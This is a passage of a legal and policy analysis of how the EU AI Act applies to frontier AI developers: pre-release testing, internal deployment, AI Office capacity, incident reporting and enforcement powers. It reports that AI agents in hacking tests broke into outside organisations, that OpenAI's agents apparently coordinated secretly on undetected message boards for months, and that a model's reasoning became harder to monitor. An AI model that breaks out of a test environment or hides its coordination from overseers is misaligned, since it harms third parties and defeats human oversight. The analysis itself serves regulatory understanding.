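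Poor testing is harder to prove, even though Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. The Commission would need experts to show that better methods were available at the time and that they would probably have changed the result. Criteria A would be open to challenge on this ground if the developer's testers had used worse tools than ordinary attackers have.

The hardest case is a company that followed every step, tested well and accepted a risk that the Commission considers too high. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission would have to argue that a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks implies some limit on what a company may leave unmitigated, and that this company exceeded it. Its best evidence might be that other developers set stricter criteria for the same risk, but it would not have that evidence if they had all accepted much the same risk. The company would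 answer that the Code left the choice to it and that a difference of opinion isn't an infringement.

Legal scholarship is unlikely to settle the question for either side. The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which Winter edits, aims to present the strongest arguments for each reading where the text is ambiguous, rather than argue for one throughout, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

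The Commission could improve its position without going to court by having the AI Office publish guidance, for example on what a cyber safety margin must cover. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter together with any guidance from the Office, and to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. A company that ignored the guidance would find it harder to argue that its own margin was appropriate, although a court could still disagree with the Office.

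The Commission is in a stronger position against a company that hasn't signed the Code, because the company must show that its own methods are adequate. If the company offers no acceptance criteria, or only vague ones, it has failed to show this, and the Commission doesn't need to argue about the right level of risk.

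## Do the rules cover a model before it is released?

The AI Act applies to a systemic-risk model once its developer has put it on sale in the EU. It is much less clear whether the Act applies in the months before, when staff train and test the model and often start using it for their own work. The Code of Practice asks signatories to control risks throughout this period, but the Act itself exempts much research and testing.

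This question mainly interested legal commentators until summer 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed two of its models were involved. One was Sol, which was probably on sale at the time because it was OpenAI's flagship, but the other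 may not have been.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during security tests, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model, and reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The internal model was not on the market. The other two probably were by 30 July, but perhaps not when they were tested. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June, so that model was probably unreleased if it was tested in April or May, and probably released if it was tested in July.

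According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported a similar case on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A company may brief a regulator out of prudence, so this doesn't mean that either company accepted that the Act applied. Both incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, which raises a separate question about penalties. But the argument over whether the Act covers a model before release will return whenever a test goes wrong.

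### What the Act leaves out

Some lawyers think the Act did not cover these tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported their view that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Three provisions support the lawyers' view, some more strongly than others.

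The strongest argument that the rules don't cover a model before release is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A test of an unreleased model's hacking ability fits that description well. The exclusion applies even if the test is unsafe or the developer has no good reason for it.

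The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the line between the laboratory and the real world isn't always clear. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, gives the example of developers who add live data to a simulated environment. The Commission might argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world test when it reached Hugging Face, but I think that argument would be hard to win. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it meets the rules. OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the attack looks more like an accident during a laboratory test.

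Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model and excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A prototype that isn't a general-purpose model can't be a systemic-risk model either, so its developer has no duties under Article 55. Recital 97 describes a narrower exclusion, for models used before release for the "sole purpose" of such activities. Under that wording, a prototype that also writes code for the company's products might not be excluded. A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so the effect of the word "sole" is open to dispute.

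Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This is what people usually mean by the research exemption, but it probably helps OpenAI and Anthropic least, because a company that builds a model to sell it has another purpose from the start.

The Act doesn't define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale, while product research includes improving a production process. He suggests that deliberately training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific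 research, and that work on making better use of a company's chips would count as product research.

He doesn't regard the comparison as conclusive. Some clearly scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous, so scale may be a poor test. The EU's data protection law takes a broader view of scientific research and includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can also be hard to determine, because a company may use a general discovery about how models learn to train its next product. But even under a broad definition of science, the developer would still have to show that science was the model's only purpose.

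### What brings development back in

The best textual argument that the rules cover a model before release comes from Article 55(1)(b), which requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. If the Act did not apply to a model before release, legislators would have had little reason to list development separately.

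The word "development" could, however, describe where a risk came from rather than when the duty begins. A company that sells a model may have to deal with risks that arose while it was building the model, such as tampered training data. To apply the duty before release, the Commission would also have to overcome the exclusion of prototypes in Article 3(63).

The notification rule also gives some support to the Commission's view, because the two-week deadline can fall while a provider is still training a model. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate their models before first placing them on the market.

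But Pistillo warns against confusing a duty to do something before release with a duty that covers every model in development. A developer might have to finish its risk assessment by the release date, and be in breach on that date if it hasn't, without being subject to Article 55 for a model it abandons during development. On that view, a dangerous test could be evidence that the developer assessed a released model's risks badly, but it would not be a breach by itself.

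The Code is much clearer. Signatories commit to assessing and mitigating risks throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market. They must find the risks acceptable before proceeding with development, use or release, and the glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Act's own rules as also covering the life cycle of models.

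OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary document that commits them to controlling the risks of their tests, whatever the Act requires. This makes it awkward for them to argue that the regulator has no authority over these risks. But it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model before release, because a company can promise more than the law requires and a voluntary document can't extend the Act's scope.

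The Commission's simplest argument avoids most of these difficulties. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before a model goes on the market. If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, the exclusion did not cover OpenAI's testing, and Article 55 applied.

OpenAI could reply that the version it tested was not the one it sold. Developers often test newer versions, or versions with weakened safeguards. The Commission's guidelines for model providers partly address this argument. They treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, as the same model. A new version of a model already on sale would therefore not count as unreleased. The courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but it would be odd if a company could escape them by switching off a filter before a test.

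The same reading could also work against the Commission. If a developer built its 2026 model on a pre-training run that had already produced a model for sale before 2 August 2025, it could claim the August 2027 deadline for older models. Somebody would have to establish when the run took place and which models it produced.

### Unreleased models at work

Besides testing unreleased models, developers use them for their own work, a practice known as internal deployment. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the kinds of work that matter most for safety, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's infrastructure. They quote Anthropic's description of its Mythos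 model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

A model in that position could do harm without reaching a customer. If it had learned the wrong goals, or someone had compromised it, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the training data of its successor.

California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Act has no such clause, and Pistillo calls its application to internal deployment an open question. He nevertheless makes a case that the Act covers most of it, which goes as follows:

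1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and the definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. A model on its own can't do much. To make it useful to staff, the company has to connect it to software, data and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system.
3. According to Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should count as having placed the model on the market.
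4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore begin when staff start using the system, even if the company never sells it.

He therefore distinguishes three cases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before any deployment from the Act. The Act covers models that a company has deployed, whether to customers or only to its own staff. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company has both built and deployed solely for scientific research.

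This scheme is attractive partly because it gives each provision a purpose. It also avoids the odd result that the Act could cover a fairly weak AI system that a company used internally but not the company's most capable general-purpose model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise thinks that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house.

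The third step, which rests on Recital 97, is the weakest. Article 3's definition of placing on the market refers to making a model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and most people wouldn't describe giving a tool to colleagues that way. Pistillo rejects a different recital, on scientific research, because it would depart from the text of an article. A developer's lawyers could make the same objection to his use of Recital 97. He could answer that Recital 97 explains a vague term and doesn't contradict it, but a court would have to decide whether that is right.

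Putting a system into service for one's own use also counts only if the use is in the Union. A developer with engineers in Paris or Dublin who use the model would probably meet that condition. If only staff in California had access, the Commission would need another connection to the Union, such as staff in Europe using the system's output. Pistillo thinks that might be enough, but says it is unclear how the Act's references to the Union will be interpreted. A company could try to avoid the rules by keeping both the model and its output away from its European offices.

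It is also uncertain where development ends. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the memorandum, puts planning, pre-training and later training all outside the Act. The memorandum itself leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all of these activities or only some. In practice, development and deployment overlap within a single project, since engineers may use one version of a model to write code while colleagues continue to train it.

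The answer affects when officials learn about a model. A signatory's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model internally. If internal deployment counts as placing a model on the market, the report is due before staff begin work with the model. If it doesn't, the AI Office may receive the report many months later, or never if the company decides not to sell the model. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer must disclose about models used internally, so even a timely report could contain little useful information.

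Under Pistillo's scheme, whether the Act covers the summer's incidents depends on whether the models involved were already in use for something other than testing. If Anthropic was only testing its internal model, the model would count as not yet deployed and fall outside the Act. If engineers were already using it to write code, it would count as deployed. The Commission would therefore want to know what else Anthropic was using the model for that month, as well as what happened in the test.

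### When a test affects outsiders

A Commission official has given another argument for applying the Act to the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

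The text of the Act offers little support for the official's reading. The reading is practical, because it leaves ordinary laboratory work alone and lets the Commission act when outsiders are affected. But when a model breaks into a company's servers, its provider hasn't supplied it to anyone in the course of a commercial activity. The provisions on research and testing don't list escape as an event that ends the exclusion, though the Commission might be able to interpret the rule on real-world testing that way. Punto Informatico called the official's reading broad and expected it to lead to legal disputes.

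Bloomberg reported another reading on 4 December 2026, in a story about the Commission's plans for formal proceedings. People familiar with the matter acknowledged that the Act exempts research, but said the incidents could amount to "a failure of risk assessment during internal research". On this reading, the breach would be the company's failure, before the attack, to consider what its model might do in a test or to take adequate precautions. The attack would be evidence of that failure.

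I find this more convincing than the idea that a model's escape makes the Act apply, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risk. It also gives the Commission a reason to examine a careless test in which nobody was hurt. But it works only if the developer owed a duty under Article 55 at the time. That is fairly easy to show for a model already on sale. For a true prototype, the Commission would have to rely on the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) and persuade a court to read Articles 2(8) and 3(63) narrowly. It would also have to reconcile its case with the official's statement that the Commission does not apply the rules during testing.

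### The facts that decide

The readings agree about the easiest cases and differ over unreleased models that escape or that staff already use:

| Situation | If only marketed models count | On Pistillo's reading | On the Commission official's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tests an unreleased model, and it stays contained | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test and affects the EU market | Outside | Outside, unless staff already use it for other work | Covered |
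| Staff in the EU use an unreleased model for everyday product work | Outside | Covered | Not addressed |
| A developer builds and uses a model solely for scientific research | Outside | Outside | Unclear if it escapes |
| A developer tests a model that is already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered, at least if it escapes |

The Commission therefore needs to establish whether each model involved in the incidents was on sale in the EU on the day of the test. If a model wasn't, the Commission needs to know whether the developer had built it from the same pre-training run as one that was on sale there, and whether staff were already using it for other work. The companies hold most of this information. Anthropic's case may need three separate answers, because a court could find that the Act covered its test of Opus 4.7 but not its test of the internal model.

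The Commission also needs a connection to Europe, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level. Bloomberg reported that the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A European victim would help to show such a risk, but wouldn't prove that the model was on the market, which the companies' lawyers are more likely to contest. The case could also continue without a European victim, because Article 55 covers possible risks, and a model that attacked an American company might as easily have attacked a German one.

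A test that falls outside the AI Act can still be subject to rules on computer crime, data protection and liability for damage, and Article 2(8) requires developers to follow other EU law while they test. But those rules mostly deal with harm to particular people or organisations, usually after it has happened, and they don't require a developer to show a regulator beforehand that it can contain the model. If the narrow reading prevails, a company could train a model more dangerous than anything on sale and use it for years in its own research, and Article 55 would not apply until the company decided to sell it.

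## Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

The AI Office can check some of what developers tell it, but the companies hold most of the evidence. Officials can read a safety framework to see whether it has the required contents, and a Model Report to see whether its reasoning is coherent. They need access to the model to check the test scores, and the company's records to check how it trained the model. They also need enough staff with the expertise to do this, and the Office has few.

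### How many people work on frontier models

Staff numbers in the press differ mainly because some cover the whole Office and others only the teams that supervise model developers. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams, some of which work on areas such as robotics and innovation. The teams that supervise model developers are AI safety, with 38 people, and regulation and compliance, with 34. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the combined staff of these two teams at 71 rather than 72.

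The lower figures seem to describe the AI safety team. Stan reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 people, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament before the enforcement powers began that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. These differences are small enough to come from when the staff were counted or who was included.

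The Commission had separately proposed 38 more posts in the Office for monitoring AI companies. These depend on the EU's 2027 budget, but the news agency AP made them sound like new arrivals when it reported that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 more people. They are probably much the same posts as the 40 or so in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which the Commission expects to fill during 2027 if it gets the money. The first contracts last one year, and the Commission may extend them to a total of six. If it fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the two teams will have about 110 people at the end of 2027.

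The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the Office has only a handful of frontier developers to watch. If it divided the 38 people in its safety team among Meta and the seven signatories of the Safety and Security chapter, each company would get nearly five. That is enough to read a Model Report carefully, but probably not enough to repeat the report's tests for every major release.

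The compliance team can't spend all its time on those companies. It also has to deal with copyright and documentation for ordinary general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus has added to the Office's work, which now includes supervising AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

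Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. But in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

Pay makes it harder for the AI Office to hire technical experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million. At the time, the Office had no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to support its work on testing models.

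### Outside help

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports Abate's appointment and the first meeting of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities. The panel gives the Office access to experts it couldn't afford to employ, but an advisory panel can't run tests week after week.

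The Commission is paying contractors to help the AI Office check what developers tell it. In May 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical help, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The work is divided into six lots, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives the amounts for three: €2 million for cyber offence, and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

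The contractors have to model how each risk could arise, propose thresholds and build tests. According to AuftragSelect's listing of the contract, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, some of the tests will be private to the Commission. This helps because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, or tune the model until it passes.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promised the Office assessments of frontier models as well as tests. The consortium also includes SaferAI, according to SecureBio (2026), which is developing the biological tests. SaferAI thus helps the Office assess models while also campaigning for it to use its powers and advising developers on their safety frameworks. These roles needn't compromise its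 work, but they suggest that the Office has few qualified organisations to choose from.

The UK's AI Security Institute started with much more money. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million, more than ten times the value of the EU contract, although that sum also had to cover staff and computing. Unlike the AI Office, the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can only test what developers agree to share.

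### What the Office can verify

Signatories of the Code send the Office three main kinds of document. How much the Office can confirm depends on the claim:

| Document | What officials can check by reading | What they need the model for | What only the company's records or staff can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whether it has the required contents, and how its tiers and margins compare with other companies' | Whether the safeguards work | Whether staff follow it when a release is close |
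| Model Report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the sample answers fit the scores | Whether the scores are right | Training compute, internal use, and any tests the company left out |
| Incident report | Whether it is complete and agrees with what victims and the press say | Whether the model would do the same again | When the company first knew, and whether there were other incidents |

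To check a company's test score, officials need more than an ordinary customer account. They need a version of the model with its safeguards off, enough computing power, and software that lets the model use tools as well as it could in the company's own tests. If the Office gets a lower score than the company did, the reason may just be that it tested the model badly. The Act allows this kind of checking, because it lets the Commission ask for access through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code.

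Training compute is harder, because the finished model doesn't record how much computation went into it. The usual estimate multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved on average. Suppose that a company trained a model for 29 days (about 2.5 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and that the chips ran at 40 per cent of it:

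10,000 × 2,500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^25

This model is at the threshold for systemic risk. If the company gave the average speed as 30 per cent, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply. An outsider might estimate the cluster's size from electricity use or chip purchases, but would need the company's logs to find the average speed.

Another common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Officials who had the model's files could count the parameters, but they would still have to trust the company or inspect its records for the number of tokens.

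Nobody seriously doubts that a flagship model's total training compute is above the threshold. Training records matter more when a model is close to the threshold, or when it is unclear whether two models came from the same pre-training run. Whether they did could determine whether the Act covered the tests that went wrong in summer 2026.

An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the letter in November. The Commission seems to recognise part of the problem, since its call for new staff includes model auditors and specialists in chips and training infrastructure.

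### Incidents the companies report, and ones they miss

The Code's deadlines for the first report of a serious incident run from the time the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or a model copying itself out of the company's control;
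- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Act's own definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that caused no serious harm.

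OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. It briefed the Commission before going public and may well have met the deadline. But officials cited by The Indian Express expected more information, so the briefing may not have been the written report the Code requires.

Anthropic's case shows a bigger weakness. If the company learned only in July about the break-ins dating back to April, even a prompt report would have reached the Office three months late.

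In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported that the Office had therefore asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

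Her explanation was that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is plausible, since Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated on undetected message boards for months before the attack (*Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, Business Standard, 2026). A company can't report something that nobody there has noticed, even if it has a duty to report it.

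Incidents may also become harder to notice. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. According to Uuk, the Commission's questions in November also covered reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

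The AI Office depended on journalists for some of its information in the first months when it could impose fines. Neither company necessarily broke the law by failing to report the cases that officials read about. Some may have been too minor to count as serious, and others may have fallen outside the Act because the model was still in development.

### Did the EU get access to Mythos?

The EU got late access to one version of Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and the access went to a body other than the AI Office. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to about 40 partner organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute also had access, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*.

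The Commission had to negotiate for access to models. In May its spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access to its new model unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet produced any, as tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reported. Late that month Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. The terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, took months to settle.

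The American government then made things harder by restricting foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Virkkunen answered that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Washington later eased the restrictions, but for some time it remained unclear whether foreign institutions could use Mythos.

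On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Neither ENISA nor the British institute got it, although the institute had been among the first outside the United States to test the original.

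ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity work, so its findings could reach the AI Office. But the Commission's statement was only about ENISA, and looking for software flaws is not the same as checking whether Anthropic has complied with Article 55. The public record doesn't show that the AI Office itself has tested Mythos.

Virkkunen had told Parliament that from August the Commission could require access to models where necessary. ENISA got access five weeks after that power took effect. The Commission attributed this to "constructive engagement", which doesn't sound like a formal order, though the prospect of one may have helped. An order might not have worked while the American restrictions were in force, since Anthropic could have had to break either American or EU law.

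### Tips from staff and customers

Since August 2026 the Office has had other ways to learn what companies leave out. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three channels:

- **The whistleblower tool** is for people who work with a provider, including employees and contractors. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.
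- **The downstream channel** is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. They can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, including those in Article 55, but they must sign the complaint and give reasons.
- **The general complaints tool** is open to everyone, but it doesn't cover the duties of model providers.

A company hacked by an AI agent therefore can't use the general tool to complain about a breach of Article 55. It can use the downstream channel only if it also builds on that provider's model. It could still write to the Office, but not through a formal complaint procedure.

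The whistleblower tool could matter most, because an employee may know about a test that the company left out of its Model Report. Anonymity helps, but only a few people at the company may know about a particular test, so their employer could guess who reported it. Many employees of frontier developers work in the United States, where EU protection against retaliation would be hard to use.

### Officials inside the companies

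Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A team there could see how staff use an unreleased model, read the training logs and learn of an incident before the company had decided whether to classify it as one. Such teams could check much of what the Office now has to take on trust.

The Act lets the Commission demand information and evaluate models, but doesn't clearly let it station officials in a company's offices. To do that, the Commission would probably need the companies' agreement or a change in the law. Placing two people at each of eight companies would also take 16 of the safety team's 38 staff. They might grow close to the people they were supposed to check, a familiar problem when inspectors work for years in one firm.

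Anthropic committed in September to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, so at least one developer accepts the idea in principle. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and it may have a say in choosing the evaluators. Under either plan, the company would still write the criteria.

### Can a small office be enough?

Regulators in other fields read companies' test results and check some of them, rather than repeating every test, and they punish companies that lie. The AI Office could work the same way, with a small staff who decide where to look, its own contractors, and the independent evaluators whom the Code normally requires companies to appoint. It can also interview company employees during an investigation, according to AP.

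The Commission's requests for information support this approach. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that gave a false figure for training compute would have to worry for years that former employees, lawsuits or investigations in American states would expose it, so the AI Office doesn't need to be able to check the figure on the day it arrives.

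The plan's weak point is the supply of evaluators. According to Lawfare, the pool of independent experts who can assess frontier models is even thinner than the Office's own staff. If the Office and the companies all hire from that pool, they will compete for the same people, and an organisation that tests a model for its developer may not be independent enough to check that work for the regulator.

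The Office doesn't have to accept inadequate information from developers, and apparently it hasn't. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says the Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. But fines for false answers only deter a company that knows the true answer. If the Office had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents were secretly coordinating, the company could have said no in good faith.

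## What has the Commission done with its enforcement powers?

By early December 2026 the Commission had used its mildest power, the request for information, to question frontier developers at least twice. It had not announced an evaluation of any model, an order to any company or a fine. This is partly because the law allows it to use some of its stronger powers only after it has met certain conditions.

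### The powers in order of force

The conditions below come from the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, which give the text of the Act as amended in July 2026. The conditions for fines come instead from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| Power | Condition | Announced use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | None for documents that the Act requires. Other information must be necessary to assess compliance | August and November |
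| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Earlier requests produced too little information, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The Office must consult the AI Board first | None |
| Required mitigation of a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None |
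| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The company offers, in a structured dialogue with the AI Office, to mitigate a systemic risk | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model or ignored a required measure | None |

The Commission headed its first requests "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. That heading could mislead a company into thinking it need not answer. Mondaq explains that, for some finished AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may leave unanswered, from requests by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider must answer, and remains responsible for a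 misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

In an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) would let officials demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. They can ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show it what they tested. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers.

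The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but the requirement makes it harder to use the small pool of qualified evaluators.

The AI Office can start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, without first requesting information from the company. But if it only wants to check compliance, it must first show that the company's answers to such a request were insufficient.

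Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, without evaluating the model. Oddly, this power doesn't extend to Article 55, which includes the cybersecurity requirements. The Commission can therefore tell a company to publish a missing training-data summary without an evaluation, but it can require better safeguards against cyberattacks only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern.

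Read literally, the text lets the Commission restrict a model or take it off the market without an evaluation, but requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand a better filter. A company facing a recall would probably argue that the measure can't be "necessary and appropriate" if nobody has tested the model, and a court might well agree.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an infringement at first sight. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that stopping a release is more than a detailed arrangement, so the Commission would risk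 losing in court the first time it used the power.

In these rules, "formal proceedings" means only the step that can lead to a fine. The Commission can use its other powers without opening proceedings. Once it has opened them and sent the company its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission can close the case if it finds no grounds for a fine, and reopen it if the company's information turns out to be misleading.

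The Commission is unlikely to run out of time to impose a fine. It has five years from the end of the conduct, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### The first requests, August 2026

According to Reuters, a Commission official said on 31 July, two days before the powers began, that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally" on the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported to it.

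The first formal requests came in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler's firm acts for companies that the Office supervises and he knew what the letters were called. Mondaq's date is probably that of the announcement, since the 29th was a Saturday and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

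The Commission asked about two subjects. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. These questions closely follow Article 55 and the Safety and Security chapter of the Code.

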